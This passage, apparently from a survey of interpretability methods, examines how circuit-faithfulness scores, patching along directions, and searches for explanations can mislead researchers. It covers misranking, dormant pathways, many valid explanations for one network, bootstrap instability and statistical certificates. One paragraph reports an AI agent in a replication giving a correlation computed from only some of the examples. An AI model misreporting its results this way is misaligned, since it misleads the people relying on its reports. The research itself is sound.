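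Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes using the method to study how a small language model continues a pattern that occurred earlier in a text, and how a network judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. In both cases the method led to a more refined explanation.

A high score means little unless the hypothesis is specific. The hypothesis that the output depends on everything permits no swaps, so it recovers 100% of the loss without explaining anything. A full test also requires a lot of computation, because it treats each path from input to output separately and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

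### How the procedure changes the score

A faithfulness score of 87% depends on the experiment as well as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrated this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* by testing Wang's circuit again with small changes to the procedure. They also compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

Their score is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's, with no corrupted baseline. (A circuit with a difference of 2 in a model with a difference of 3 scores 67% by this measure.)

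| Change to Wang's procedure | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the signals on individual connections, not the outputs of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use activations from another sentence, not an average | Lower, though the difference was statistically clear only for whole heads |
| Remove heads without regard to their position in the sentence | Lower |
| Average over more sentences to get the replacement value | Higher |
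| Compute a percentage for each sentence and then average | Substantially higher |

The last change can alter the result. Suppose the full model's logit differences for two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Averaging the differences first gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 150%, which average 112.5%.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions in the sentence. When Miller and colleagues tested those connections at those positions, the median score was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did. If Wang and colleagues had seen this figure, they might have trusted the circuit less or drawn it differently.

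The average also hides large differences between sentences. Some scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, but the spread was wide even without these extremes. The circuit behaves like the model on average because sentences where its logit difference is too large offset those where it is too small.

Some of the variation arises because different replacements test different things. Setting activations to zero removes the information that a name should come next, so a circuit that passes this test must include whatever computes that information. Replacing activations with their average leaves the information in place, so the circuit only has to choose the name. Miller and colleagues confirmed that the choice of replacement matters, using two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. An earlier study had reported that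 three automatic search methods failed to recover the right circuit in these transformers. Its searches replaced activations with those from other inputs, but its definition of the right circuit was based on setting activations to zero. When Miller and colleagues used the same replacement for both, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

So the phrase "the circuit for this behaviour" is incomplete without the type of replacement used. That would be manageable if the score at least ranked circuits in the right order once a researcher had chosen a procedure.

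### When the worse circuit gets the higher score

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether it does. They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of parts, because a larger circuit has an obvious advantage. For each circuit they measured two things:

- Faithfulness is how close the circuit's probabilities are to the intact model's, on 100 prompts.
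- Behaviour is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model, on 100 other prompts.

One study uses the term "misranking" for cases where the circuit with the worse behaviour has the higher faithfulness. It tested for misranking in four language-model tasks with published circuits, including one on indirect objects, and in ten small networks from InterpBench, a collection of networks with known mechanisms.

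In the first experiment, which used no search method, Geng and colleagues edited the published circuits by swapping anywhere from one part to three quarters of the circuit for the same number of other parts. Resampling, which takes the replacement activations from other prompts, misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits in the language-model tasks.

For one of these tasks, Greater-Than, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a later year. Behaviour here means whether a circuit produces a later year, rather than whether it agrees with the model. Resampling activations misranked 4.4% of pairs of circuits, while setting them to zero misranked 53.4%, which is no better than chance. The mistakes were also serious, because the higher-scoring circuit produced a later year less often, by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

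However, replacing signals with zero is not always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published circuit for indirect objects with edited versions of it, replacing signals with zero misranked 3.9% of pairs, while replacing them with averages misranked 33.9%.

In the second experiment, the circuits came from four automatic search methods. ACDC tries removing connections one after another. EAP estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, and EAP-IG is a refinement of it. Edge-SP learns which connections to keep by gradient descent. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared only circuits found by the same method. These are the results for the language-model tasks:

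| Search method | Misranked pairs: resampling | Averages | Zeros | Average loss in agreement (resampling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

The study's main finding is the 13.2% to 24.4% in the first column of results, and the last column helps in judging how much it matters. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, a single different answer changes the behaviour score by 0.33 points. An average loss of one or two points is therefore only three to six answers, and some of these pairs might swap ranks on a new set of prompts. Resampling, the most natural kind of replacement, does lead to some serious mistakes, but most are small. Among the edited circuits, which varied more in quality, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings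 under resampling involved a loss of five points or more.

Changing the formula for the score barely helped. Across the four methods, faithfulness measured by probabilities misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, compared with 16.4% for a score based on logit differences and 17.6% for one based on differences in probability.

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still compute during the test, but on inputs that include replaced signals. A circuit may score well because it works well with those signals, even if it is a poor copy of what the model normally does. To test this explanation, they selected 100 misrankings that had held up on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged and restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 cases, again on both sets of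 prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the places where excluded signals enter the circuit, typically a single one, was enough.

This makes context distortion a plausible cause, but 96 out of 100 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search could try up to 50 restorations per case and needed only one to work. The result would be stronger evidence if the same search seldom overturned rankings that were right to begin with. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored signals may also supply information the circuit could not have computed, so they offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not as a better score.

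The main limit of the study is that its standard for judging scores is itself based on an intervention. Nobody can run a circuit by itself, so Geng and colleagues had to intervene to measure its behaviour too, and they always did so by resampling. When the score under zeros conflicts with behaviour under resampling, they treat resampling as correct. Some evidence supports that choice. Measured this way, the known mechanisms in the InterpBench networks agreed with the intact network on 97% to 100% of answers, and Wang's circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99%. But the published circuit for another task, completing the documentation of a Python function, agreed on only 34%, so either that circuit or the standard is poor. Even perfect agreement would show only that a circuit gives the right answers, which it might do by a different mechanism.

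Researchers have begun training systems to maximise faithfulness. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses trial and reward to train a program that prunes connections in GPT-2 small. For each task, the program starts from the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest, out of roughly 32,000. It gets a higher reward for smaller circuits and a heavy penalty if faithfulness drops below a target. Because such a program might exploit the score, Khadka added checks. The circuits contained most of the components that people had identified by hand, removing the circuits from the model destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size did not work. These checks help rule out a meaningless circuit, but they don't rule out the error Geng and colleagues describe, because a random circuit is a much weaker comparison than another good one.

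### A patch through a dormant pathway

All these experiments change whole heads, layers or connections. If features are directions in activation space, researchers would rather patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. One method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the output in the desired way when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that the method can find such a direction even in a part of the model that doesn't influence the output that way in normal computation.

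The number that is 1 for French and −1 for English can serve as an example again. Suppose the same layer computes a second number. It is 0 for every ordinary text, but if it were positive, later layers would write in French. The model normally keeps track of the language somewhere else. The layer's activation is (1, 0) for a French text and (−1, 0) for an English one. A researcher now patches from the French run into the English run:

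| What the researcher patches | The English activation becomes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| The first number | (1, 0) | None |
| The second number | (−1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | The model writes French |

To patch along a direction, the researcher measures how far each activation lies along it and adds the difference to the activation being patched. The French activation lies 1/√2 along the diagonal and the English one −1/√2, a difference of √2. The patch therefore adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to the English activation (−1, 0), giving (0, 1), which never occurs in normal use. Only the first number differs between the languages, and only the second can change the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant.

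Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. The S-inhibition heads send their signal about John's position through the residual stream to the name movers. The feed-forward layer in layer 8 lies between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for it. Makelov and colleagues searched that layer for a direction that would make the model treat the names as if their order were reversed. They then ran the same search in the residual stream, where the signal should be.

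| What they patched | Fall in the logit difference | Wrong name wins |
|---|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that can affect the output | 127.5% | 63.1% |

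Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model (hence the minus sign), but patching a single direction in it removed almost half of the preference for the right name. Makelov and colleagues then tried removing the disconnected part of that direction, which should make no difference if the direction is genuine, and most of the effect disappeared. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

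Makelov and colleagues expect the illusion to be common because feed-forward layers have many dimensions that don't affect the rest of the model. The layer in their example has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect. They think the illusion may also explain why researchers can sometimes change what a model gives as a landmark's location by editing weights in a layer that doesn't seem to store that fact. If the edit activates a dormant pathway, its success isn't evidence of where the fact was stored.

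Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They consider the directions that Makelov et al. call illusory to be facts about how a network represents things, and they argue that the test for illusions also flags directions that everyone accepts.

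Their example is a small network from Makelov's own paper. It turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals *x*. The third number carries *x* to the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the first is disconnected from the output. Patching the third number from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5, as it should. But the output depends only on the activation's component along (0, 2, 1), and the third number's direction, (0, 0, 1), has a component of (0, 0.4, 0.2) along that line. Patching with that component alone gives an output of 1.8. The accepted direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so it fails the test.

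The 20% figure depends on (0, 0.4, 0.2) being shorter than the original direction. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss even larger, but in this network rescaling removes the loss, and the output is 5 again. The illusory direction, the diagonal between the first two numbers, keeps 40% of its effect without rescaling and all of it with rescaling. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the illusory one in this network, with or without rescaling.

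Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 small is weak. The patch made the wrong name win in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas they report figures of around 85% for their own work on another model. They take the 4.2% figure to mean that the search found nothing. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection. They argue that several parts of a model usually contribute to the same task, so one part that reliably shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it seldom changes the answer, because three such parts together would change it.

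The two groups agree on what the patch does to the activations, but disagree about whether an explanation should include a pathway that only an intervention activates. In the three-number network, the question has no clear answer because the network could equally well be copying *x* in either of two ways. Rotating the coordinates gives the supposedly illusory direction the role of the third number. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but point out that a similar rotation in a transformer would mix the activations of separate parts, such as the neurons of a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

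A dormant pathway that works may be good enough for steering a model, but the −8% is the most important number in the table for understanding how GPT-2 small normally completes the sentence. Patching the whole layer gives that layer exactly the activations it would have had with the names in the other order, and the model's preference for the right name gets slightly stronger.

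## Can several different explanations pass the same tests?

The three-number network that Makelov and Wu argued over could be copying its input to its output by either of two routes. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one the evidence allows, so neither route is identifiable in this network. Researchers who find a circuit that passes their tests usually call it "the" circuit for the task, as if no other circuit could have passed. Since 2025 several teams have looked for rival explanations that pass the same tests, in tiny networks and in language models, and have found many. They disagree about how much this matters, which depends partly on how many experiments a researcher runs.

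### Two ways to compute "one but not both"

The function XOR takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A programmer could write it as "(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)". She could also write "(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)". The outputs are identical, but the steps in between differ:

| *a* | *b* | *a* or *b* | not (*a* and *b*) | *a* and not *b* | *b* and not *a* | XOR | Neuron U | Neuron V |
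|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nobody can tell from the outputs which method a network uses. Looking at its neurons may not settle the question either. Their activations aren't limited to 0 and 1, so the researcher has to decide which ones count as 1. The last two columns show two neurons in an imaginary network whose output, (U + V − 1)/2, is right for all four inputs. If every activation above 0.5 counts as 1, U computes "*a* or *b*" and V computes "not (*a* and *b*)". If the cut-off is 1.5, U computes "*a* and not *b*" and V computes "*b* and not *a*". Both descriptions fit every activation in the table.

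A researcher who only compared activations would accept whichever description she tried first. An intervention gives her more information. With both inputs at 0, U is 0 and V is 1. Suppose she replaces U with its value for the input (0, 1), which is 1. Under the description with "or", both steps are now 1, so the output should be 1. Under the other description, both steps are still 0, so the output should be 0. The network's actual output is 0.5, which matches neither prediction.

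### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on XOR and similar functions. The networks were so small that the researchers could list nearly every candidate explanation and test each one. The main example has two hidden layers with three neurons each. They searched this network in two ways, which correspond to the two ways researchers usually work.

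One way to explain a network is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part of the network with the rest deleted and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for every way to label its neurons as logic gates that stayed consistent from layer to layer. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or 45,543 in total, counting a label and its mirror image (with 0 and 1 swapped) as the same.

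The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. A network of this depth could implement 56 different formulas for XOR, and Méloux and colleagues tried two of them. They searched for groups of neurons that behave like the steps of each formula when activations from other inputs are swapped in. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula. Swapping activations separated the two descriptions of U and V, but it did not single out one formula here.

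The 45,543 readings are less varied than you might expect from their number. If each of six neurons in a circuit had three acceptable labels and the choices were independent, that circuit alone would have 3⁶ = 729 readings, and most would differ only in a detail or two. But the researchers report that most of the explanations are incompatible, and even two incompatible explanations would be enough to show that passing the tests does not single out the true one.

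Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of places for an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one place for an algorithm. Choosing the simplest explanation would still have left more than one.

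XOR is a very simple task, though, and a harder one might allow fewer explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to about four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. This is weak evidence about large networks, because they had to make those layers as tiny as the XOR network's to search them.

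### When the translation does the work

The search that starts with an algorithm relies on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if someone can match its variables to the network's states so that changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the matching state.

For the sentence about John and Mary, a simple algorithm needs only one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm answers with the other name. John, the giver, was named first, so the answer is "Mary". Replacing the variable's value with the one from a sentence whose giver was named second changes the answer to "John".

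To test whether a language model does the same, a researcher uses an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates stand for the variable. The researcher replaces them with their values from the other sentence, converts everything back into activations and runs the rest of the model. The score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the algorithm's answer.

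Distributed alignment search, the method that Makelov and colleagues criticised, only lets the map rotate the activation space. This suits the common assumption that networks store information along directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it, and some information in networks does not seem to lie along directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, therefore worked out what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then fits every network that meets five conditions:

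- Someone could list all the possible inputs one after another, as is true of finite texts.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The reason is that activations which differ for every input work like serial numbers. A flexible enough map can store a table listing the value of the algorithm's variable for each serial number. After a swap, the map can look up activations that produce whatever output the algorithm requires, and the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The match is perfect, but the map itself carries out the algorithm.

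The conditions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second condition almost certainly holds for a transformer with random starting weights. They concede that the third can fail in theory, although language models seem able to produce all of their outputs in practice.

They then trained such maps, using a small reversible neural network in place of the rotation. They looked for the algorithm about the order of the names in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learn the task. Yet the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random, so in practice a perfect match did not require the condition that the network solves the task.

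Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers. In another experiment, a three-layer network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that both pairs matched or neither did. With rotations, an algorithm that first checks each pair fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which suggests where the network checks the pairs. With flexible maps, the same algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly.

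The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of examples. One algorithm in the experiment with pairs scored about 50% with every kind of map, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it. More importantly, a map they trained on sentences with some names failed on sentences with other names. Testing on new names is a good way to detect a lookup table, because the table has no entries for them. Testing on new sentences alone isn't strict enough, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

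Sutter and colleagues suggest restricting the map to rotations when researchers have reason to think the information lies along directions. Otherwise, they suggest reporting how the score rises with the map's complexity and testing whether the map generalises. Their results offer some support for simple maps. In the 410-million-parameter model, the score for rotations tracked the model's own accuracy during training, whereas an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% from the start. They acknowledge that they can't turn this into a formal argument for rotations. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotations too had learned part of the task.

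### Seventy-five circuits for copying

No one can list every possible explanation of a language model, but researchers can extract circuits for the same behaviour repeatedly and compare them. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this for a copying task in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The model reads a sequence such as A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They built the sequences from tokens in four frequency bands, from common to rare, and added a fifth, mixed condition. To find circuits, they used ACDC, a search method that tries removing connections one at a time. They ran it three times per condition on each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

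The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and contained different connections. These differences alone do not establish that the models copy rare tokens by a different method. Connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also improved copying in the other bands. In the four larger models, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal signals between rare and common tokens also did not disturb the copying.

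They conclude that the circuits are different samples from a set of parts that do the same job. The search method makes this likely. When either of two connections is enough, ACDC deletes the first one it tries and then has to keep the other. Which one it keeps depends on the order of the search and on small differences between prompts. Even repeated runs within a single frequency band produced different circuits.

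A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it could have found one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue the model had to copy from the text, and after another it had to ignore the text and use a memorised list. In six models, removing components showed directly that the two rules relied on different groups of them, and the researchers' comparison of circuits detected this difference. The comparison could still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and it does not measure differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

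How the researchers scored a circuit also mattered. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. Circuits scored this way looked up to 85 percentage points more accurate than when the researchers kept only the selected connections. The extra connections fill the gaps in a poor circuit, which hides how it differs from a good one.

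### How many neurons does it take to turn Scar into Simba?

In an essay from Goodfire, the language model Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has hardly any effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) examined how much such a demonstration proves. He chose his own groups of 12 neurons in smaller models, not the original 18, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group.

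In Yavuz's experiment with questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a small model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons made no difference. The effect carried over to rephrased questions and to new ones. Although the group passed these tests, giving the neurons their values from questions about other countries did not change the preference, because their activations were nearly the same for every question. The model's preference depended on that steady signal, but there was no sign that the signal was related to any particular capital.

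Each riddle has two steps, such as finding the main character of a film and then that character's enemy. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the first step alone. In three models from different families, this made the model prefer the first-step answer ("Simba" in the Lion King riddle) in 28 of 32 cases, while doing the same with random neurons never did. For the Lion King riddle, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 cases, the 12 neurons included two non-overlapping subsets that could each change the preferred answer on their own.

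Two such subsets may not be two separate mechanisms. The effects of the neurons in these groups roughly added up, and addition alone can produce interchangeable subsets. If each of 12 neurons shifts the preference by 0.5 and the model's initial preference is 2.2, any five neurons will reverse it, so the group contains two separate subsets that each work. If the initial preference is 3.2, reversing it takes seven neurons, and two separate subsets would require 14. Yavuz found the same pattern, with separate subsets in 13 of 15 cases when the initial preference was below 4 and in 4 of 13 when it was higher. He calls the result exploratory because he picked the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data.

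Part of the effect was also disruption. Patching the same neurons with activations from an unrelated riddle removed most of the model's preference for the right answer, so the group does not encode only "Simba". Calling them "the Lion King neurons" therefore claims too much, although the demonstration is sound.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that it does not matter if several explanations pass the same tests. On this view, if an explanation predicts what a network will do and shows how to change it, someone with those aims has no reason to care that other explanations would work too. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over dormant pathways as a disagreement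 about what an explanation is for.

This reply works when the rival explanations agree about everything the researcher needs to know. The 75 copying circuits are an example, because each one copies tokens in every frequency band. The reply fails when the explanations agree only on the inputs someone has tried. The Clock and the Pizza both add correctly, but damage causes them to fail on different sums, so a researcher who chooses the wrong one will mispredict a damaged network's errors. A researcher who finds several explanations should therefore look for an input or an intervention on which they disagree.

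### Circuits as estimates

Some of the variety among circuits arises simply because researchers work from a limited number of prompts. A pollster who asks 1,000 people reports a margin of error, because another 1,000 would give a slightly different answer. People who publish circuits seldom report a comparable margin. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured it in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*.

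Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate such errors from a single dataset. It creates a new dataset of the same size by drawing prompts at random from the original, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some prompts appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all. They made 100 such datasets for each of three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters), and used methods from the EAP family to search for a circuit with each dataset. They compared circuits by their overlap, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 14 have about this overlap, since 14/26 = 0.54.

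Changing the search settings had an even larger effect. On the Greater-Than task about years, two settings for one Llama model produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections, only three of which were shared (an overlap of 0.086). Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of prompts, so we can't choose between them based on accuracy.

The low overlap comes partly from the models and partly from the methods. Méloux and colleagues also computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small for each prompt. The effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size, so a connection's importance depends heavily on the prompt. With EAP's quick estimates, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

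These numbers may understate the overlap between good circuits, because many circuits in the study were poor, and poor circuits are likely to differ. The bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 44% of prompts on average. For the indirect-object task, the Llama circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The overlap measure also counts every connection equally, so it could be low even when circuits share a stable core, as they did in the copying task. Overlap was higher, around 0.8, when the researchers drew fresh datasets from the same source or paraphrased the prompts.

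Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from a lack of identifiability. More prompts and better estimates would reduce sampling error, but no amount of data can help researchers choose between explanations that fit all possible data equally well. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 0.8. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly recommend repeating the search and keeping only the connections that turn up in most runs.

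*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applies statistical tests to six published circuits individually. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. The synthetic circuits, which people had written into a network by hand, came close to the ideal, while those that researchers had discovered in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

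### The price of a claim

How many experiments would be enough to establish a claim about a network's mechanism? He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a general answer. They define a certificate as a procedure that may stop after any trial and declare the claim true, and that declares a false claim true with a probability of at most α. The average number of trials it needs is at least

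log(1/α) / *D*\*

where log is the natural logarithm. *D*\* is the information distance between the real mechanism and the nearest one that would make the claim false. It measures how much evidence a single trial provides, on average, for telling the two apart when the experimenter chooses trials as well as possible.

For example, suppose the claim is that patching a certain set of attention heads changes the model's answer as intended more than 90% of the time, and that the real figure is 94%. The nearest mechanism that falsifies the claim has a rate of exactly 90%, so

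*D*\* = 0.94 × log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 × log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.01

With α = 0.05, log(1/α) is log 20, or about 3, and the certificate needs at least 3/0.01 = 300 trials on average. The number depends steeply on how close the real rate is to the threshold:

| Real success rate | *D*\* | Least average number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.051 | about 60 |
| 94% | 0.010 | about 300 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | about 5,200 |

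If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials is enough, and the explanation isn't identifiable. Whether this happens depends on which experiments are possible. He and colleagues describe two small networks, one with loops and one that is a simple chain, whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities at a given delay. Someone who only sets inputs and reads those outputs can never tell the networks apart, but recording a single unit inside gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials.

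They applied this to attention heads, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with those from a sentence with a different answer, and counted how often the model then preferred that answer. The circuit size, as they call it, is the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds often enough. It is much smaller than the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues, because the other heads keep running as usual and the chosen set only has to carry the answer at the end.

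At a 90% threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads, while five models with the same architecture, trained by another project using one recipe but different random seeds, need two each. At a 95% threshold, some of those five need two heads and others need three, although all the models do the task almost perfectly. A different number of heads doesn't prove that the algorithm is different, because a pair of heads counts as a circuit if it succeeds 95.1% of the time but not if it succeeds 94.9% of the time. In one model, the circuit's size went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training.

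The same sharp threshold makes it unreliable to try many candidate sets on a batch of prompts and report the best one, as researchers typically do. The best of many candidates has often been lucky, so its score tends to be too high. When the claim was false by half a percentage point, it passed under this practice 38% of the time with 100 prompts per candidate and 16% with 2,000. Under the certificates, which take the search into account, none of these false claims passed in 3,600 attempts.

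He and colleagues then tried certificates on seven chatbot-style models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. They searched for promising sets of heads, then wrote down each claim and a predicted range for the number of interventions needed to test it before running the experiment. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the claims, compared with the 80% the ranges were meant to cover. Every certified set also passed on a separate sample of prompts.

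This is an impressive demonstration that the method works and that the resources it needs are predictable. But a search and a pilot experiment had already picked out the candidates, so the result doesn't mean that 220 of 223 published circuits would pass. The claims were also modest. "At most three heads are enough" is true if one set of three works, even if fifty other sets work as well, and it doesn't specify what the heads compute.

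Ruling out alternatives takes far more work. The researchers needed about 1,000 interventions per model to certify that no single head was enough, and 100,000 to 300,000 to certify the same for every pair. These checks let them state the exact circuit size in 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Three models from one family all recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two heads, while those with 0.5 billion and 3 billion each needed exactly three.

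### Checking what has already appeared

A certificate covers a claim that someone has stated precisely and tested afresh. Most published findings don't meet that standard, and peer review doesn't reliably separate the sound ones from the unsound. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) begins with the two accounts of how networks combine card shuffles. Reviewers had accepted both before a third team showed that each was partly right.

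Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post failed replications, small counterexamples and criticisms of papers at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered over forums, chat servers and private messages. Users would turn recurring problems into guidelines, such as running a method on a random network, testing it on a random sample of the data instead of chosen examples, and following a probe with an intervention. The platform would also record which earlier claims each finding relies on, so that when a claim fails, people could see which findings are in doubt. Lan and colleagues have not yet built the platform, and they warn that a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

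*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does some of this checking automatically. AI agents read a paper or report along with its code and data, run the code, try to reproduce the results from scratch, and test whether the finding holds for a new model or new data. The agents answer a list of yes-or-no questions about each step. Bai and colleagues tried the system on 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten produced by people and twenty by AI agents.

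More than 90% of the pieces of work had at least one failure in reproducibility, and 80% had at least one in coherence, such as a conclusion that went beyond the results. These figures sound worse than they are because each piece faced many questions, and a single failure in any of three runs counted. Many failures were missing software packages or mismatched array sizes, which are a nuisance but don't make a finding false. Most of the work came from AI agents, so the percentages are weak evidence about research by humans.

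Human checkers, who spent an average of 2.2 hours on each piece, found 87 problems. The system found 67 of these and 51 that the humans had missed. The checkers rated the system's judgements highly, but there were only three checkers, all co-authors of the study, and only one examined each piece.

Some of the problems were serious. In one replication, an AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between a circuit and the full model, but three fresh attempts all produced 0.72. The agent had calculated its figure from only some of the examples, which a reader of the report could not have noticed. When Bai and colleagues prevented their system from running code, its agreement with the human checkers fell from over 80% to about 45%.

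## How do the tools perform on networks whose mechanism is known?

Rerunning someone's code can show that a finding is reproducible, but the finding may still be wrong about the network. Testing a method on a system whose design is known can expose such errors, as two researchers showed when they tried neuroscience methods on a computer chip.

### Donkey Kong transistors

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari game console. Engineers understand this chip at every level, from single transistors (its electronic switches) to the parts that fetch instructions and add numbers. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors. The resulting map was accurate enough to simulate the chip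 starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording treated the three games as an animal's behaviours and the transistors as its brain cells.

Jonas and Kording first examined the wiring and then carried out a lesion study. In neuroscience, this means damaging part of a brain to see what the animal can no longer do, and its counterpart in a neural network is ablation. They locked one transistor at a time in the "on" state and checked whether each game still displayed its first picture.

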